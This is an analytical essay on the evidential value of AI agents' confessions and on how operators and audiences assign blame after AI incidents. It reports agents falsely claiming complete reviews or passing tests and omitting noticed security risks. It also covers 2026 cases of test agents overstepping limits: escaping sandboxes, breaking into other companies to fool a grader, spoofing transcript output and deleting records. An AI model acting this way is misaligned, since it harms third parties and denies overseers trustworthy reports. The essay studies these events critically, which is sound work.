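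In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists in which one item normally appeared over 99% of the time, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then inserted a reason to omit that item into the model's own written reasoning. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked the model why it had left the item out.

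| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Model disclosed extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Model disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

The planted reasons usually worked, but the models usually gave some other explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The results for extreme reasons may partly reflect training that discourages models from repeating hateful text. The plausible reasons are closer to what an operator would want to know about, and disclosure of those varied greatly between models. The paper also doesn't make clear whether models were asked the question in runs where they had listed the item after all. If they were, the reported disclosure rates are too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

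The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

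gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 76% has gained 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. Measured this way, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

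However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues show that models' self-explanations are informative on average, over thousands of small judgments. But an operator who publishes an agent's confession is relying on a single explanation, and readers cannot tell whether it is misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because asking a model to explain itself can change its decision.

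### Reports of what an agent did

An agent's motive may be unknowable, but its actions are in the transcript, so it should be able to report them correctly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do, using twelve models and five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

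Even by that generous standard, the agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files, so 80.4% of the reports from incomplete runs were misleading. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A language model judged the wording of the reports, but the count of files came directly from the transcripts.

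Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That is a minor concern, since a typical session had 59 actions and a full list would be too long to be useful. A more serious problem is that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of what it had done. Some reports also gave results for work the agent hadn't done, such as "All tests pass" in a session where no tests had run.

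Asking another model to check an agent's report may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare 99 claims with the logs, and it found support for 66, while a human coder found support for 36. The researchers therefore declined to draw conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were false.

An agent's report can also omit a danger the agent noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects containing a planted file that could run in place of a legitimate software module. In the 62 trials where the planted code ran, agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. One agent reported that the file had never run, although the audit record showed 19 executions.

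These were routine reports, which tend to make the work sound finished. When an operator asks an agent for a confession after a disaster, the agent may instead overstate its fault by accepting whatever blame the question implies.

### What a confession can still establish

Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an agent's critique of its own output cannot be independent evidence, because the same statistical process generated both. They call such a critique a "post-hoc mirage", and warn that crediting agents with intentions shifts liability away from the people who configured them. They also oppose treating execution logs as a view into an agent's mind. This is sensible for questions about motive, but a log of commands can still establish what the agent did.

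*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording an agent's stated intent at each step and comparing the tool calls it reports with the calls that separate software intercepts. The comparison would expose calls the agent invented or hid. If the agent wrote that it wanted to rule out a network fault, the intercepted calls would show whether it ran a network check, but not whether it did so for that reason.

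An agent's confession is still useful as a lead. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes the Replit agent as saying it had violated a directive in replit.md, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Anyone with access to the project could open that file, check when the directive was added and look for the command that violated it. Crane similarly compared the PocketOS agent's quotations with his project's rules.

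The Hackaday article also reported, incorrectly, that Replit had no rollback feature. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice, and might have lost it for good if he had treated the agent as an expert witness.

Text that an agent wrote before or during the act is better evidence than its later explanation. The agent wrote it before anyone asked for an account, and the text may have influenced what the agent did next, as the planted reasons did in Hao and colleagues' experiment. For example, Summer Yue's agent ran a command containing a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". That comment is better evidence of what the agent was doing than its later statement that it remembered her instruction.

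What an agent wrote before it acted also has limits as evidence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it began writing its reasoning. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented premises to support it. Written reasoning can therefore be a rationalisation even when it comes before the answer. It may also be missing. Only 670 of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

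### What an apology does to trust

A machine's apology can affect people even if it is poor evidence. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research, mostly from 2020 to 2023, on apologies by robots, chatbots and similar systems. Early studies found that an apology can repair trust after a failure, but the effects were mixed. In one 2017 study, an apology restored the machine's likeability well but did less for its perceived intelligence. That seems reasonable, since a machine that apologizes may still repeat the failure.

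This research mainly concerns machines that apologise to their own users. An operator who publishes an agent's apology addresses a wider audience, which may include people the agent harmed. If the 2017 result also applies to that audience, the apology could make them like the agent more without giving them grounds to rely on it. Harland and colleagues note that too much trust in a system can put its users at risk.

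They divide an apology into twelve components, which include accepting responsibility, expressing regret, promising reform and following through. In their example, a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book replaces the book and puts away the phone that distracted him. A model can easily write the words of an apology, but following through usually falls to the operator or the maker, as when Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund and the company separated its databases. Grok's apology included the promise that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Techdirt noted that, days later, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

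## When AI companies are the operators: how they described their agents' break-ins in 2026

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. Each company had trained its models, chosen which safeguards to switch on and kept the test logs, so outsiders had to rely on it for most of the evidence. Each also published later accounts that differ from its first.

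### OpenAI's first account

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

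The models had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task requires a model to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. They escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them.

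OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run the test without the filters it uses on its public products. The test prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI explained that it wanted to measure the most the models could do. This is a sensible reason, since a filter that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. But these choices left the test environment as the main barrier between the models and everyone else's computers.

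A careful reader could therefore learn from the first post that people had deliberately removed safeguards, but the post did not mention any earlier warnings. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was true, but it did not say when. The team received the alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

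Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. OpenAI promised a technical report.

### The warnings OpenAI described in August

OpenAI published that report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This phrase covers only one of the four things an operator may mean by "the agent decided", which is that nobody ordered the act. There is good evidence for that, but OpenAI's documents considerably weaken the other three claims.

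In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and using the internet when it should not have had access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

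OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is plausible, because large companies often fail to pass warnings on. But it excuses the individual leaders more than the company, because OpenAI staff had seen the board and linked it to the test.

The two documents also differ slightly in how much fault they admit. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which concedes that somebody ought to have acted. The technical report says only that the same signals "could have" done so.

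OpenAI had a system for reading its models' written reasoning and flagging dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. Still, the company is conceding that it could probably have prevented the attack.

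The models did pursue their goal obsessively, as "hyperfocused" suggests, but the August documents also show that OpenAI had trained the main model involved "to be highly persistent and diligent in its work" and had unintentionally rewarded some cheating during training. OpenAI then gave the agents tasks that many could not finish. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.

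The table compares sentences about the agents with sentences about the company and its staff.

| OpenAI's statement | Agents as subject | Company or staff as subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "the models were hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" | "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities by running this evaluation without production classifiers" |
| OpenAI, summary, 26 August | "the agents discovered ways to exploit our research infrastructure" | "we did not enable the same level of safeguards as our externally deployed systems" |
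| OpenAI, technical report, 26 August | "the agents were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended" | "the on-call response staff advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required" |

The tone of the sentences about the agents changed little between July and August. The last column changed more, from a description of how OpenAI runs tests to a specific decision made on a particular day.

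### What METR found about the agents' motives

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's.

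About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face.

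METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. OpenAI's July post, by contrast, had described an attempt to obtain "test solutions". OpenAI's version of the test did not have the scorer the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

The difference affects how a company can prevent another attack. If agents attack systems to get answers, the company can hide the answers better. If they do it to fool the grader, they may attack any system that appears to them to be connected to the grading, whether or not it holds answers.

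METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the reasoning dates from before and during the attack. OpenAI's first account of the motive was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

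METR also found that the instructions were narrower than OpenAI's July description suggests. Each agent was told to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some had ethical doubts, and one declined to take part, but such doubts rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and no agent did so.

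This makes the break-in a fairly clear case of agents acting against their instructions. OpenAI could have used that as an excuse more than it did. As with PocketOS, the instruction did not excuse OpenAI from enforcing a limit, and it knew by early July that its agents had got past one.

### What METR could not check

Before the investigation started, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how training had produced the behaviour, or how OpenAI responded. METR could therefore test OpenAI's claims about its agents much better than its claims about its staff. OpenAI is the main public source for the decision of 27 June.

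That admission is still credible, because it harms the company making it, which California later sued over the attack.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The complaint about the terms is fair, but the investigation still produced a finding that differed from OpenAI's first account.

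Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The cases it found were small tests, including one in which a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out subtler tampering, which would have been harder to detect.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, another LessWrong post, points out that the transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those times and could check its method against only 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some of the agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically so that other agents could tell who wrote them.

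The two reports of 26 August are hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR wrote that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI meant only that the tampering had not deceived them. METR's statement is more specific and includes examples.

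Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive code submission without making clear that the submission was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

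### Anthropic's revised accounts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

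In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The prompt falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. It did not tell Claude to stay off the internet or limit where it could look, so Anthropic could not say that Claude had disobeyed such an order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that finds a working connection then still has an instruction not to use it. If it has only been told that it has no access, it learns just that the prompt was wrong or,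 as Claude often did, concludes that the internet it has found is fake.

In its July post, Anthropic attributed the connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to the repairs without fully accepting the blame. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

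Accepting an operational failure protects a company's product, even though it can look like the more modest course. Customers can expect Anthropic to disconnect a machine from the internet. They would be more worried by a model that recognises a real company and attacks it anyway. Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error", also protected its product.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew part of its first explanation. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which led them to dismiss signs that the internet was real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

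The evidence came partly from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in its transcript and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

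Anthropic's July claim that Claude had believed it was in a simulation came from Claude's written reasoning. The company conceded that it should not have relied on this alone. Like many operators, it had treated an agent's explanation as evidence, although it was far better able than most to check it.

| Anthropic's statement | Agent as subject | Company as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | "it treated them as part of the exercise" | "Neither we nor our evaluation partner were aware of this misconfiguration" |
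| Anthropic, 31 August | "the model was willing to take harmful actions on the real internet" | "we had been largely relying on a single layer of defense" |
| Anthropic, September | "Mythos 5 behaved recklessly despite considerable evidence" | "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" |

OpenAI first described what its models had done and later added failures by its staff, while Anthropic first described a badly configured test and later added faults in its models. Counting the sentences that have the agent as their subject won't show which account is more honest, because in Anthropic's case the sentences that blame the agent were the harder ones to publish.

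Other details became less favourable. The September assessment states that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned. In July, Anthropic cited the unreleased model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In October it disclosed further unauthorised actions by its agents, including a false tip to the police.

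### The dispute over "rogue"

In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's July post. The DW article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also referred to OpenAI's "rogue models".

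The media researcher Hannes Cools and the journalist Eoin Higgins have criticised the word "rogue" for hiding human decisions. The Hugging Face case supports them, because a reader who knows only that a model went rogue will not ask who left the monitoring off or who let the test continue in June. The word also suggests a break with the model's earlier behaviour, but OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the companies, because reporters supplied the word and OpenAI's post described several human decisions.

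"Rogue" also covers very different conduct. Many of OpenAI's agents knew they were outside their task. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed the exercise included it. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task. A company would need a different remedy for each, and the people whose systems the agents entered would probably judge each one differently too.

A good reply to the criticism is that somebody has to describe what the agents did. OpenAI's staff did not plan for hundreds of agents to find one another, divide up the work and attack another company. An account that listed only the staff's decisions would leave out the most important news for anyone else who runs many agents at once, and would make the incident look like an ordinary security lapse. After the break-in, METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate what drove the agents,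 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers can't do that without describing what the agents did. The sentence "Agents that OpenAI was running without its usual monitoring attacked Hugging Face" describes the behaviour, includes a human decision, and is barely longer than a headline that uses "rogue".

Defenders can add that the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. Anthropic deserves a good deal of credit, because the two affected organisations it could reach in July had not noticed anything. Without its search, the public might never have heard about the intrusions.

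OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have identified the company anyway. But OpenAI did come forward the day after it made the connection, and it later published warnings that its staff had missed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Few people were accusing OpenAI of malice, though, and a lack of malice doesn't rule out carelessness.

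Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis, and OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary. Publishing early was still right, since other organisations needed to check their systems. Reporters who repeated the first explanations should have treated them as provisional, especially claims about what the agents had believed or wanted. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

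## How often organisations deflect blame, and what audiences do with it

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their agents' break-ins and later corrected those accounts. Most organisations say far less when an AI system causes harm, and nobody seems to have counted how often agent operators blame the agent, a user or a supplier. The closest evidence comes from studies of public incident collections, which volunteers and institutions compile mainly from press reports about all kinds of AI.

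### Counts from incident collections

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, which volunteers maintain. They looked for ten kinds of response, from protests to changes in the law. The most common, found in 541 incidents (51%), was a public statement by the party responsible for the harm. Compensation was much rarer, at 6%, and the product or feature was discontinued in only 4%.

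The figure of 541 combines denials, justifications and apologies, so it is not a count of excuses. Xiao and colleagues class them all as acknowledging harm, even when a company denied everything. In one of their cases, Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. In another, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update it. A language model did most of the coding and was 87% accurate on the type of action when compared with human coders.

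Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response, meaning an official, unprompted public statement in which an organisation allegedly responsible directly acknowledges the incident. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% did not meet this definition.

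Many of the tagged reports described what victims, parents or legislators had said. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often blamed a user or a third party. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

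Only five reports contained an official response. (The paper gives the total at that point as 64, but five out of 163 fits the 97%.) One of the responses was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. The five organisations could hardly deny what had happened. They promised to learn from it but did not explain what they had learned.

Xiao and colleagues found a statement from the responsible party in half of all incidents in one collection, while almost none in the other collection had an official response. The gap is probably mainly due to their counting any public statement, including a quote in a news story. Companies may usually answer reporters' questions but seldom volunteer an account. Tagging in the second collection also started late, which lowers its count, so the gap does not measure how reluctant companies are to respond.

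*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting deflection. The study combined 9,705 entries from three collections and used a language model to extract the responses and sort them into 32 types. One type, "Avoidance & Denial", covers organisations that publicly reject responsibility, deny that any harm occurred, refuse to act, or keep quiet about a harm they know of. It accounted for 288 of 23,994 labels and appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified records, depending on the collection.

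The researchers call this figure a likely underestimate, because silence rarely produces a news article. Their method probably lowers the figure further. They used one article per incident, usually the first that the collection linked to, so they would miss a denial issued a week later. They also asked the model to extract "mitigation" actions, and a model might reasonably leave out a denial. Finally, they excluded 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, which would include many silent companies. There are also errors in the other direction, such as a record that counts as denial because an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

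An organisation can also take more than one position on the same incident. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that Air Canada, which had admitted the chatbot's mistake, also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Whether someone classifies the airline as accepting or deflecting blame therefore depends on which statement they count.

None of these figures measures how often people who run agents deflect blame. Typical entries in the AI Incident Database are Tesla crashes, deepfake scams and harmful social media feeds. Xiao and colleagues used entries from before December 2024, and Richards and colleagues downloaded theirs in March 2025, four months before Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The collections also depend on what journalists choose to cover. The figures are still good evidence that public statements are much more common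 than compensation, at least in cases that reach the press.

### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Whether a company benefits from blaming its AI system depends partly on whom people blame once they learn that the system cannot pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000, which produced 398 records. The researchers first taught them a simplified legal test, under which someone is at fault if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

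One case resembles the PocketOS deletion. A restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server and asks it to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the system deletes order data more than a week old without asking him. Most of the data belongs to a neighbour's electronics shop. The neighbour had set up the shared account without labelling the files and ignored two emails recommending backups.

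The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the user and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault in the server case because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but noted that the system could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

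Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day were more capable of planning or feeling assigned slightly more fault to the AI system in the case, but the correlations (0.12 and 0.11) were too weak to distinguish from zero. People can apparently blame an AI system without believing that it has much capacity to plan or feel.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. The researchers use "blame leakage" to mean blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user instead of to the company. The amount of leakage depends on where the AI system's share should have gone, and the researchers used two standards to decide that.

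The absolute standard assumes that the company should take the whole share:

leakage = AI system's original share − rise in the company's share

The proportional standard assumes that the other three parties should keep the same shares relative to one another:

company's expected share = 100 × company's original share ÷ (100 − AI system's original share)

leakage = company's expected share − company's new share

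Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript initially divided the blame in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then redistributed the AI system's 15% in different ways.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | None |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None, after rounding |
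| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

Juror P099 scaled up everyone's share, which counts as leakage only if the company should have absorbed it all. Juror P033 moved the AI system's share to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share.

By the absolute standard, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 records (73%) in which a juror had blamed the AI system, and by the proportional standard, in 26 of 95 (27%). The second total excludes two jurors who had assigned all the fault to the AI system, which left no proportions to preserve. The researchers ignored differences of up to one percentage point, or up to a tenth of the AI system's share if that was larger.

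The lower figure better shows whether jurors turned against the victim or the user, since P099's view of them relative to the company hardly changed. The higher figure matters to the victim, who can lose money whether or not jurors turned against them. If a court deducts the victim's share of fault from the damages, P033's second answer costs the victim another $15,000. Both percentages exclude the three-quarters of records in which the AI system was assigned no fault. Of all 389 valid records, 18% showed leakage by the absolute standard and about 7% by the proportional one.

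Some jurors may have been right to move the AI system's share of the fault to the user when they could no longer blame the system. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the facts so that the company had not contributed to the harm, and about a quarter of the records that blamed the AI system came from those cases. Nguyen and colleagues also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still an option, so some jurors may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered.

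All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience of online studies. They worked alone from a one-paragraph description, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate together. The result is a reason to worry about victims and users when a company blames its AI system, but the 27% and 73% figures are not estimates of what juries would do.

In the last round, the researchers explained how fault would affect payment, and in a few records the jurors' answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay. Those who explained their change generally gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover damages, and repeated the reasons for the original 50%. Asking people why they accepted an operator's account may therefore not reveal what persuaded them.

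### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how blame changes with the amount of choice an AI system has. In five studies, British and American participants read a story about someone hacking bank accounts for money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without it. Participants could blame every party heavily because they rated each one separately.

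The main comparison had three versions: a human ordered an AI system to hack the accounts, a human asked it only to make money, or the AI decided to seek power and money for itself after an ordinary exchange with a human. In another study, the human and the AI swapped roles in the first two versions. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
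|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the human to hack, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

A human who did not order the crime received much less blame, which is what an operator who says "the agent decided" is hoping for. But a person who only asked a machine to make money still received substantial blame, with a rating of 50.

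It made almost no difference whether the AI system also chose the goal. An operator may therefore gain little by claiming that an agent chose its own goal, if people already believe that it chose the harmful means.

The reversed roles suggest participants also held humans to a higher standard. They gave 94 to a human who chose to hack, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see humans as freer to refuse an order or depart from it.

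A further study also asked participants to judge the company that had developed the AI system. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, it ran no such tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. This suggests that a company won't reduce blame by saying it did not know about a risk, at least when it could have found out by testing.

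Introducing the developer lowered the ratings for the human user, especially when the AI system had itself chosen to hack, but barely changed those for the AI system. The user's average blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story divided the system into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The model received 70 and the tool 79. Participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

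An operator could use this effect without saying anything false. "The model misread the request, the harness approved the command and the hosting company carried it out" may accurately describe an incident, but listing so many components may also make the operator's own part look smaller. However, Carro and Lagnado compared answers to the divided version with answers from an earlier study and did not randomly assign people between the two, so differences between the samples may explain part of the drop. All five studies also used variations on one story about bank fraud, so the results may not apply to a deleted inbox or a hostile blog post.

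### How responsible an overseer feels

People who supervise an automated system also judge themselves. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone running into problems. Each time, a screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure.

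People who could select only one action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash than the others did. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The single-action group chose faster and more accurately in the first nine videos, as expected, since the assistant never removed the right answer.

These feelings seem fairly reasonable in the single-action group, where people could only take the action or do nothing, and rarely chose to do nothing. An engineer who can only approve an agent's command or leave the job unfinished is in a similar position.

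In the other groups, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, although none of the options could have prevented the final crash. A company could make a supervisor feel responsible for an outcome by offering a choice between two useless actions. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". The experiment suggests how someone in a moral crumple zone might come to accept blame as well as receive it from others.

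According to the paper's abstract, participants' judgments of the AI system did not differ between groups, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Judgments of the developer did not differ significantly. The participants were not trained drone supervisors, and nobody's job or safety was at risk. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt, which may differ a good deal from how responsible a manager or a victim would consider them.

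### Delegation and dishonesty

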